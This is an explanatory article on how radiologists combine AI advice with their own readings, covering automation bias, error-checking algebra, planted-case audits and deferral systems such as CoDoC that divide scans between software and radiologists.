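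A later analysis puts the result in more familiar terms. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, counted how often the radiologists came down on the same side as the panel across 15 findings. They did so 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it, or about five fewer errors in every 1,000 judgements. (Agarwal and colleagues report a much lower figure, 73%, because they count decisions about treatment or follow-up for just two broad categories of finding.)

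Average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's probability for a finding made radiologists more accurate when that probability was close to zero, but less accurate when it was intermediate. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there less accurate.

Where the AI improved the radiologists' reading, the AI alone did better still, so the radiologist's check made its reading less accurate. When the AI gave a probability in the middle of the range, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, but their advantage was larger if they hadn't seen its answer. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that it is best to give most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist with AI.

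They worked out how to divide cases between the AI and radiologists for airspace opacity, a cloudy area of the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood. If missing it costs less than about $100, a $10 reading by a radiologist is rarely worth paying for, so the AI should decide nearly every case. If a miss is extremely costly, a radiologist should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those should not see the AI's prediction. These numbers are for one 2019 algorithm and one finding, and a more accurate algorithm or better-trained radiologists would change them.

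### Two mistakes in using AI's advice

More information shouldn't make a careful reasoner less accurate, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. They described a radiologist's updated estimate with an equation:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = w × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + v × log(odds before)

Odds are another way of writing a probability. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 20% is odds of 0.25. The strength of the evidence is the factor by which the AI's result should multiply the odds. For an ideal reasoner, w and v are both 1. For the radiologists, w was estimated at 0.26 and v at 0.88.

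The low value of w reflects automation neglect, the tendency to give a sound AI result too little weight. Evidence that should have tripled the estimated odds of disease raised them by only about a third. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, found the same pattern.

The AI made some readings worse because of a second mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The radiologists treated the AI's evidence as entirely new, even though they were looking at the same X-ray and had already taken much of that evidence into account. Automation neglect can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up better off.

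Suppose 10% of patients have an airspace opacity. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%. The AI's estimate is 25%. Since 25% is well above 10%, the radiologist takes it as further evidence of disease and, with the weights above, raises their own estimate to about 48%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same faint shadow. If the AI usually gives higher scores to shadows like this one, 25% is mildly reassuring and the radiologist should have lowered their estimate.

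The researchers estimate that radiologists who treat the AI's evidence as new information would adjust their assessments in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and the AI did make them less accurate in those readings. It also made them slightly less accurate in another 52.4%, where the direction was right but they could overshoot, and much more accurate in the remaining 25.1%. Weighted by frequency, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel.

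The radiologists lowered their probability estimates when the AI's was close to zero. This doesn't fit the simpler explanation that they fear lawsuits over missed disease and so report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's.

Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would address the first mistake but could make the second worse, since a radiologist who adjusts their assessment in the wrong direction would then adjust it further. Training would also have to teach them to recognize when the AI's reading adds information they haven't already seen.

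### Which radiologists benefit?

In this experiment 48% of radiologists became more accurate with AI, and the rest got no benefit or became less accurate. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed data on 140 of them and found that years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before did not predict who benefited.

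Weaker radiologists also did not reliably gain more from AI. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between low skill and large gains when they measured both on the same patients, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they measured skill and gains on different patients. Using the same patients can easily make weaker radiologists appear to gain more, because someone who happens to read a set of X-rays badly will probably do better the next time, with or without AI.

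Whether the AI was right mattered much more. Its wrong predictions made radiologists less accurate overall and on half of the individual findings. Radiologists let through, or even adopted, some of the errors their check is supposed to stop.

Martin's analysis, which uses all 227 radiologists, reaches a partly different conclusion. It also measures calibration, or how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated gained more from AI, and among equally well-calibrated ones, the less accurate gained more. The calibration result makes sense, since people who know how often they are wrong should be better at judging when to take advice. But both effects are modest, and neither was statistically significant when Martin repeated the analysis on a list of 140 radiologists supplied with the earlier study's data.

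### Does the same thing happen in other fields?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results depend heavily on what the combination is compared with. The table gives them in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

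| Comparison | Average effect of combining |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against people or AI, whichever was better | −0.23 |
| Against the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| Against the better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

The first row shows whether AI helps people, and the last shows whether people help an AI that is already better than they are. On average, they made its results worse. Radiology studies often test whether AI helps radiologists, and readers then take them as support for human review, which depends on whether radiologists help the AI.

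In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the combination 69%. At identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, radiologists' checks should improve accuracy most for general-purpose models that radiologists still outperform, and least for the best single-task products.

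People may be able to learn to work with AI better than they did in these experiments. A reanalysis of the same papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that few of the studies gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the studies that did. Explanations of the AI's reasoning were associated with better results when people also got feedback and worse results when they didn't. This evidence is tentative because the original researchers didn't set out to test feedback, but it suggests that hospitals could try sending radiologists later test results for cases where they overruled the AI.

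More recent evidence from radiology is mixed. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer*, a review of AI for three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement when either junior or senior radiologists used it. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a review of fracture detection, found that junior doctors with AI did worse than senior doctors with AI after adjusting for scan type. However, Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reported that an AI for brain aneurysms improved detection when radiologists used it in practice. That is good evidence for giving radiologists the software, but it can't show whether they did better with it than the software would have done alone.

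Language models add a further complication because they explain their advice. In a chest imaging study led by Jiyoung Song, good explanations made readers more likely to accept correct advice but could also lead them to rely on wrong advice, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Readers with more expertise seemed somewhat less likely to be misled.

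### When does a check reduce errors?

A little algebra shows how good a reviewer has to be. Suppose the AI gives a yes-or-no result and is wrong on a share e of scans. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share b of the results that were correct. The share of scans still wrong after review is:

e(1 − c) + b(1 − e)

The first part is the errors the reviewer leaves in place and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Review helps only if this total is smaller than e, which simplifies to:

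c × e > b × (1 − e)

If an AI is wrong on 2% of scans and a reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer would correct 100 of the 200 errors in 10,000 scans. But the reviewer may also overturn some of the AI's 9,800 correct results. Overturning 1% of them would add 98 errors and cancel nearly the whole benefit. Overturning 2% would add 196 and leave 296 errors, about 50% more than the AI made alone.

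The more accurate the AI, the stricter the requirement becomes.

| AI's error rate | Share of correct results a reviewer can overturn before review does harm, if they catch half of the errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% |

The reviewer's two rates also tend to rise and fall together, because a radiologist who overrules the AI more readily will correct more of its errors but also overturn more of its correct results. Both read the same image, so a scan that misleads the AI will often mislead the radiologist too, which lowers c.

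When a radiologist overrules an AI's yes-or-no result, only one of them is right. Review therefore reduces errors if and only if the radiologist is right in more than half of these disagreements. A hospital could check this by following up only the scans on which the two disagreed, which is much less work than finding the correct answer for every scan.

For single-task software, the answer also depends on whether findings outside its task, such as the tumours that Spine AI does not flag, count as errors. Counting them raises e and gives the radiologist more to correct.

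### Weighing missed disease against false alarms

So far every error has counted equally, but missing a cancer is usually worse than recalling a healthy patient. Radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues made recommendations as if a false alarm were about half as bad as a miss. Many people would consider missing a fast-growing cancer much more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have a disease. The AI misses 50 of them and raises 150 false alarms, so its error rate is again 2%. Two hypothetical reviewers each correct 100 of these 200 errors. Most of the cautious reviewer's changes are dismissals of the AI's findings, which remove 90 false alarms but also dismiss 40 real cases. The findings this reviewer adds catch 10 missed cases and create 20 false alarms. Most of the suspicious reviewer's changes are added findings, which catch 40 missed cases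 but create 195 false alarms. This reviewer also removes 60 false alarms and dismisses 5 real cases.

| | Missed cases | False alarms | All errors | Harm if a miss counts as 2 false alarms | Harm if a miss counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 650 |
| With the cautious reviewer | 80 | 80 | 160 | 240 | 880 |
| With the suspicious reviewer | 15 | 285 | 300 | 315 | 435 |

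Adding the cautious reviewer reduces the AI's total errors, while adding the suspicious one increases them. If a miss counts as ten false alarms, however, the suspicious reviewer improves on the AI and the cautious one makes it worse. The cautious reviewer helps only if a miss counts as less than about 2.3 false alarms, and the suspicious one helps only if it counts as more than about 3.9.

Because a miss is worse than a false alarm, a radiologist should need more evidence to dismiss an AI finding than to add one. If a miss is ten times as bad, adding a finding is worthwhile when the radiologist is right more than one time in eleven, but dismissing one is worthwhile only when they are right more than ten times in eleven. If a miss is only twice as bad, the thresholds are one in three and two in three. A hospital can't tell whether its radiologists meet either threshold if it only reports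 how often they disagree with the AI.

Lowering the AI's threshold so that it flags more scans could provide some of the suspicious reviewer's benefit without a reviewer. A fair test would therefore compare that reviewer with an AI set to raise the same number of false alarms.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Reading old X-rays for an experiment differs from looking after patients, and some of the differences favour the radiologist. The clearest is access to the clinical history, which improved the radiologists' accuracy in the experiment. In a hospital, they can also telephone the doctor who ordered the scan.

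Earlier scans may matter even more, since a spot that hasn't changed in five years is much less worrying than a new one. Agarwal and colleagues used only patients without previous X-rays, so their radiologists couldn't make this comparison. General-purpose AI was still very poor at comparing scans in May 2026. In *ABRA* (2026), a test in which models operate a radiology viewer, the models handled the software well but scored near zero at finding new lesions on follow-up scans.

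Neither advantage is sure to last. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's makers, describes a model that drafts X-ray reports using the patient's earlier images and clinical context. A radiologist would add less to software that used this history well.

The participants also knew that nobody would be treated on the basis of their answers. There is some evidence that this didn't make them careless. They were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally reported the same X-rays, and a possible $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. It is harder to say how a fear of missing disease or being sued would affect the way they treat the AI's advice.

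A short experiment also couldn't show what happens as radiologists get used to a system over months or years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as they began using an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year.

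The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have begun checking it less carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, but deaths are a crude measure of reading accuracy. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many of the rejected clots were real and how many of the accepted ones were not.

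## Why do radiologists let AI's mistakes through?

A hospital's records may show that a radiologist reviewed every AI result, but not whether they would have noticed a wrong one, because a careful review and a quick click look the same when the AI is right. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to prevent it. The most direct test is to give radiologists wrong AI results on purpose and count how many they accept.

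### Twelve wrong ratings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The ratings used BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

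| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the inexperienced radiologists misrated about ten of the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions. The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, misrated six or seven.

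These figures don't show how often this happens in hospitals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the suggestions didn't come from a real AI. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the radiologists might have scored below 80% even without help, and a wrong rating is not always a missed cancer. But the result is more worrying in one respect, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave the radiologists plenty of chances to discover that the system was unreliable.

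The result can be consistent with the automation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found, though the two seem to conflict. A radiologist who moves only a little towards the AI's answer will still change the final rating if the case was close.

People may also follow bad advice whoever gives it. In an earlier experiment led by Gaube, humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). Double reading could have the same problem if the second reader knows what the first decided. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that most of the 46 English screening centres in one trial allowed the second reader to know the first reader's decision.

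### False reassurance

A smaller study found a similar effect with a real AI product. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British screening programme to read 60 mammograms, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI would be wrong on nearly half.

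With AI, the readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%, which means a typical reader found five or six of them instead of ten. So when the AI did not flag these cancers, readers overlooked some that they could find unaided.

The readers did better on 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged. Their specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, which Taib's team took as a sign that readers can dismiss false alarms. But the AI marked every area that scored 10 or more on a suspicion scale of 0 to 100, and it showed readers the scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the marks scored 35, 35 and 10. When reading without AI, six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman; with AI, two did. The low scores may have reassured them, just as the absence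 of a mark reassured them about the cancers the AI missed.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found the same tendency in a larger set of 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Three radiologists shared the double reading, first without AI and then with it. After seeing the AI's results, they changed 168 individual readings from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

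They also raised 71 fewer false alarms, or about three fewer for each additional cancer missed. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists had become more willing to recall women because so many of these mammograms showed cancer, and that the AI, which was set up for ordinary screening, reduced this effect.

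Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixated on 0.44 points a second instead of 0.47. This drop was small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so they may have looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them. Looking less at unmarked areas isn't always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved.

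Experience seems to protect radiologists better against false alarms than against false reassurance. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in the brain. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, but very experienced readers didn't change their ratings. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists were also better than beginners at resisting suggestions that were too high. But when a suggestion was too low, all three experience groups were equally susceptible, according to Kocak and Cuocolo. A senior radiologist is therefore a weaker safeguard against a wrong all-clear than against a false alarm, and in screening the wrong all-clear is more dangerous.

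### Checking a drafted report

When software drafts the whole report, the radiologist can question a wrong sentence by reading the draft, but to catch a missing finding they have to search the image as if there were no draft. Omissions are common. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* reports that in one large chest X-ray study, evaluators judged that 18.5% of AI reports and 17.8% of radiologists' reports missed something.

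In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists wrote better chest X-ray reports when they started from an AI draft. But a senior radiologist then revised every report before the hospital used it, so the improvement doesn't show that the juniors could have caught the draft's errors on their own.

*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that AI drafts cut the average time to read and report a CT scan from about 26 minutes to 13. The researchers also asked the readers whether the AI had biased them towards wrong conclusions. Readers can't reliably answer that, because they don't recognise the mistakes they accept. The paper leaves accuracy and safety to separate studies.

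A better test puts known errors into the drafts. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), researchers used GPT-4 to write simulated drafts and planted one to three errors in half of them. But the experiment had only three radiologists and 20 scans, too few to reliably estimate how often errors get through.

### Rare mistakes and wandering attention

Part of the problem would exist without AI, because people more often miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) showed this in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones, under invented names, into the ordinary work of an American hospital. None of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, where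 half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful when they thought the patients were real.

Laboratory research suggests two causes: when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner, and they want more evidence before reporting one (Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*). Radiologists' readings of the mammograms used by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues point to the second cause. In the original screening, radiologists found 61% of the cancers and wrongly recalled 2% of the healthy women. In the study, without AI, they found 81% but wrongly recalled 33%. They had become more willing to recall women, which does not mean they had become better at seeing cancer.

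Attention may also fade during long, repetitive work. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the plan for the English trial mentioned above, reports that radar operators become less accurate over time and that English screening readers do similar work, going through batches of 30 to 50 women's mammograms. In the trial, the two readers worked through each batch in opposite orders, so that they would tire at different points. This did not increase cancer detection. Radar may be a poor comparison, since a blip disappears while a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

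There is less direct evidence about how radiologists monitor an AI that is nearly always right. Kocak and Cuocolo describe an experiment in which 30 radiologists and trainees read 120 chest X-rays. More accurate AI improved their performance but also made them more likely to accept its suggestions. Accepting them more often is sensible on average, but it makes radiologists more likely to let a mistake through when the AI fails. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

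The fewer mistakes an AI makes, the less practice a reviewer gets at catching them. British screening readers must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. If seven in every 1,000 women have cancer, as in the earlier example, a reader who reads 5,000 would see 35 women with cancer.

| AI's sensitivity | Cancers it misses among 5,000 women | How often a reviewer meets one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 | Every 7 weeks |
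| 90% | 3.5 | Every 15 weeks |
| 98% | 0.7 | Every 17 months |

The remaining mistakes are also likely to be harder to spot, because a better AI will tend to catch the obvious cancers first. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that radiologists more often dismissed a real cancer because of the AI's reading when the signs were subtle. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the seven cancers that the weakest AI misses each year, which is 3.5 cancers. If the same reviewer catches only a fifth of those missed by the best AI, because they are rarer and fainter, the review finds one extra cancer every seven years. Over that time the reviewer will have read 35,000 women's mammograms and could have wrongly overruled the AI on any of them.

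### Is it blind trust never to overrule?

BoneXpert estimates a child's bone age, a measure of how mature the bones are, from an X-ray of the hand. Its maker, Visiana, launched it in 2009 to replace the radiologist's rating completely. Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology*, sent a survey to 282 radiologists in European departments that used it, and 97 replied. Of these, 40% said they never overruled its bone age, and another 43% said they overruled it in fewer than 5% of cases.

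There is a good case that deferring to the software is sound judgement, though it could be automation bias. The software's typical error was 0.45 years against the average of six human raters. Thodberg and colleagues, whose team includes Visiana, consider this better than human accuracy. If one radiologist disagrees with software this close to the average, the radiologist is probably wrong.

BoneXpert also screens out some doubtful cases itself. It rates each bone separately, discards any that look unusual or whose ratings differ too much from the rest, and rejects the X-ray if fewer than eight bones remain. The radiologist therefore never sees a rating for many of the images BoneXpert is most likely to get wrong.

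Even so, 17% of respondents no longer looked at the image, so they couldn't have noticed an error on it. An answer of "never" also means less from a department that ran 20 analyses a year than from one that ran 3,500. The survey didn't test whether the radiologists would have spotted a wrong bone age.

More encouragingly, 60% said they still needed to look at the X-ray for signs of disease, such as abnormal bone growth or Turner syndrome, a genetic condition. Someone who accepts every bone age the software gives but still checks every image for disease is using it sensibly. Nakamura and colleagues wanted the same division of labour for spine scans.

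### An earlier disappointment

Radiologists had a similar experience with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. American hospitals adopted it widely, at a cost of more than $400 million a year by one estimate that Kunar cites. But studies led by Fenton in 2007 and Lehman in 2015 found little benefit in cancer detection. Between those studies, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) acknowledged the debate in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* but expected CAD to become increasingly important.

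CAD's many false marks were an obvious weakness, and today's software is much more accurate. Kunar also points out that researchers typically tested CAD on sets of mammograms with far more cancers than are found in real screening. People search best when cancers are common. The same criticism applies to many of the experiments described here, including those of Taib and Al-Bazzaz.

CAD also changed how people read images. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that wrong marks made some readers miss cancers they had found unaided. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane blames part of CAD's failure on the way radiologists read alongside it. Nobody knows how much of the failure this explains, but better software alone won't fix that part.

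### Which remedies work?

Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's result. CAD's history is a reason for caution about this advice, because the FDA already required American radiologists to read the image first. Kunar tested the idea on students with no medical training, who searched 1,000 mammograms for cancers that researchers had pasted onto 100 of them. The students missed fewer cancers and raised no more false alarms when the CAD marks appeared after their first answer than when they saw the marks from the start.

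Making the software optional worked less well. In another of Kunar's experiments, students chose to see the marks on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks always appeared, but raised far fewer false alarms.

In an experiment led by Pesapane and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's rating did little to protect specialists from its mistakes. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they read the mammogram first, they changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. This may be because people search less thoroughly when they know help is coming. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study in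 which readers looked at less of the image on their first pass if they were going to see CAD results afterward.

Explanations had a larger effect in Pesapane's experiment. Heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the AI, roughly halved both rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the session with heatmaps always came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice. The researchers had also altered the ratings by hand, so if the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original analysis, radiologists could have spotted false ratings because the two didn't match. When an AI is really mistaken, its heatmap may fit the mistake.

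Other evidence suggests that explanations do little to help clinicians catch AI's mistakes. In a study led by Jabbour, biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy from 73% to 61.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, not a significant improvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The simulated system in Dratsch's experiment also offered a heatmap, but radiologists still accepted most of its wrong ratings. Pesapane advises treating a heatmap as a reason to look again, because it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

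In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the AI is and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the experiment tested neither. Radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study could see a score for every mammogram and still missed 39 cancers, so a score is at best a partial remedy. Taib's team would instead adjust the AI's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers. That would add marks to check, and their readers already took 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on those with none.

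*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that readers who were told beforehand about the software's weaknesses relied on it less but still benefited from it. The effect of such a warning may fade after months of correct results, however. Training people to search more thoroughly is harder, and *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that showing people where they had looked didn't help.

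Planted test cases can show whether a check is working. Evans and colleagues proposed using their method as a routine audit, and a hospital could extend it by attaching wrong AI results to some of the planted mammograms. The audit would need a fair number of cases, because even with 50 cancers, a measured miss rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 44%. That is useful for judging a department, but each radiologist in the original experiment saw only about eight planted mammograms, too few to judge anyone individually.

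It is less clear whether planted cases would make radiologists more alert. In laboratories, showing people a burst of images with many targets can change how they search for rare targets afterwards, but Evans and colleagues did not test this in the clinic. The radiologists in their study learned that a mammogram was planted only if they tried to report it as abnormal. A hospital that wanted radiologists to learn from their mistakes would also have to tell those who cleared a planted mammogram.

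## How can a system decide which scans need a radiologist?

If radiologists find it hard to judge when the AI is right, a hospital could send most scans to either the software or a radiologist, and only a few to both. Agarwal and colleagues recommended this division after their experiment on chest X-rays. It requires a reliable way to choose the scans that no radiologist will see.

### Three ways to divide the work

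In *Beyond Assistance*, a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on that experiment, and cardiologist Eric Topol argued that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes the three arrangements they proposed.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the radiologist does |
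|---|---|---|
| AI first | Prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records | Interprets the scan |
| Doctor first | Drafts the report and suggests follow-up | Interprets the scan before the AI contributes |
| Case allocation | Handles some scans entirely | Reads some scans alone and others with AI |

A department could switch between AI-first and doctor-first workflows. Rajpurkar and Topol imagine a trauma centre that puts AI first for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor first when it is teaching trainees.

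Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that the leaders favour case allocation, which can take several forms. The AI might clear normal scans, the patient's risk might determine how many radiologists read a scan, or the difficulty of the case might determine who reads it.

The scientists' main argument, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, is that radiologists who read alongside AI ignore some of its good advice and accept some of its bad advice. If radiologists never see the AI's result, it can't mislead them, but they also lose advice that helped some radiologists who were unsure.

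Rajpurkar later suggested a way to keep that benefit, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026). The AI would read the cases it was confident about. Clinicians would read the rest and see the AI's result only when they were unsure. The evidence for this is that errors fell by ten percentage points when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident. But under this scheme, most of those cases would already have gone to the AI. Unsure clinicians would mostly see results the AI was also unsure about, and in the same research such results made readings worse. The scheme could still work if the AI had to be much more confident to read a scan alone than to give advice.

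Rajpurkar and Topol did not think the software was ready for everything they proposed. They were waiting for general systems that could handle the range of tasks a senior trainee does, but Rajpurkar said, "We're not there yet." They also thought AI would have to get much better at handling clinical context before it could routinely prepare cases. In 2026, general models still often answered confidently when they should have declined, a serious weakness in a system that must refer the right scans to a radiologist.

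Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in such systems because he co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which is developing one. Interviewed for Orenstein's *Getting Along With AI* (2025), he acknowledged that the evidence of bias comes from narrow tools and that general systems might change how well people and AI work together, which would weaken his case for keeping them apart.

### How radiologists see it

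Radiologists have been more willing to let AI clear normal scans than to let it work unsupervised in general. Curtis Langlotz told Orenstein that AI might work best without human oversight on screening scans that are almost certainly normal. When AI detects disease or sorts urgent cases, Langlotz wants a person to judge its results. Rajpurkar sees the disappointing experiments as a reason to separate the roles, while Langlotz thinks they show a need to train clinicians better. Comparing a good division of cases against well-trained radiologists using AI would settle this, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

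Nina Kottler, who oversees clinical AI at the American company Radiology Partners, argues that specialists who can read the image themselves should oversee the AI's findings, and that patients don't want AI to care for them on its own. In *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, nine of 17 radiologists said human judgement should take priority when a reader and the AI disagree, and the other eight wanted radiologists to discuss the case.

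In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to wait for more rigorous testing before authorising autonomous AI (Oakes, 2020, *Radiologists to FDA*). Their objection covered software that identifies normal scans, and they cited research showing that algorithms often did poorly across varied patient groups (AuntMinnie, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*).

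Rajpurkar and Topol want independent bodies to certify how AI performs in clinical work, which they say goes beyond the FDA's usual role. In December 2026 the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme, but it accredits the facilities that use AI rather than the AI itself, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026).

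### How deferral works

Case allocation needs a deferral rule, by which the AI hands a scan to a person instead of deciding it. A basic version has three steps:

1. The AI gives the scan a score, for instance from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease).
2. The system estimates, from past scans with similar scores, how likely the AI is to be wrong and how likely a radiologist is to be wrong.
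3. The AI keeps the scan if it is the more reliable of the two at that score, and otherwise hands it over.

The second step needs both estimates. If the AI is wrong on 10% of scans with a certain score and radiologists are wrong on 15% of the same scans, handing those scans to radiologists would be a mistake.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, an early system of this kind built mostly at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It never needs the image, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product without changing that product.

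If the AI's score for a mammogram is just low enough to count as clear, a radiologist might catch a cancer the AI missed or raise a false alarm. If the score counts as suspicious, the radiologist might correct a false alarm or dismiss a real cancer. To decide whether to send the mammogram to a radiologist, CoDoC estimates the chance of each outcome from past mammograms with similar scores and weighs them according to how much the hospital values sensitivity over specificity.

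Cancers are rare, so there may be only one or two past cases near any given score. Cut-offs that fit those cases perfectly may fail on new patients. CoDoC smooths the data by letting each case also influence the estimates at neighbouring scores. Smoothing made little difference with large datasets but improved results with small ones.

### What CoDoC achieved

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. The counts below are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages.

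| Who reads the mammograms | Cancers found, of 414 | False alarms, of 25,442 |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, with arbitration | 280 | 990 |
| AI alone | 269 | 1,550 |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 283 | 790 |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 294 | 1,250 |

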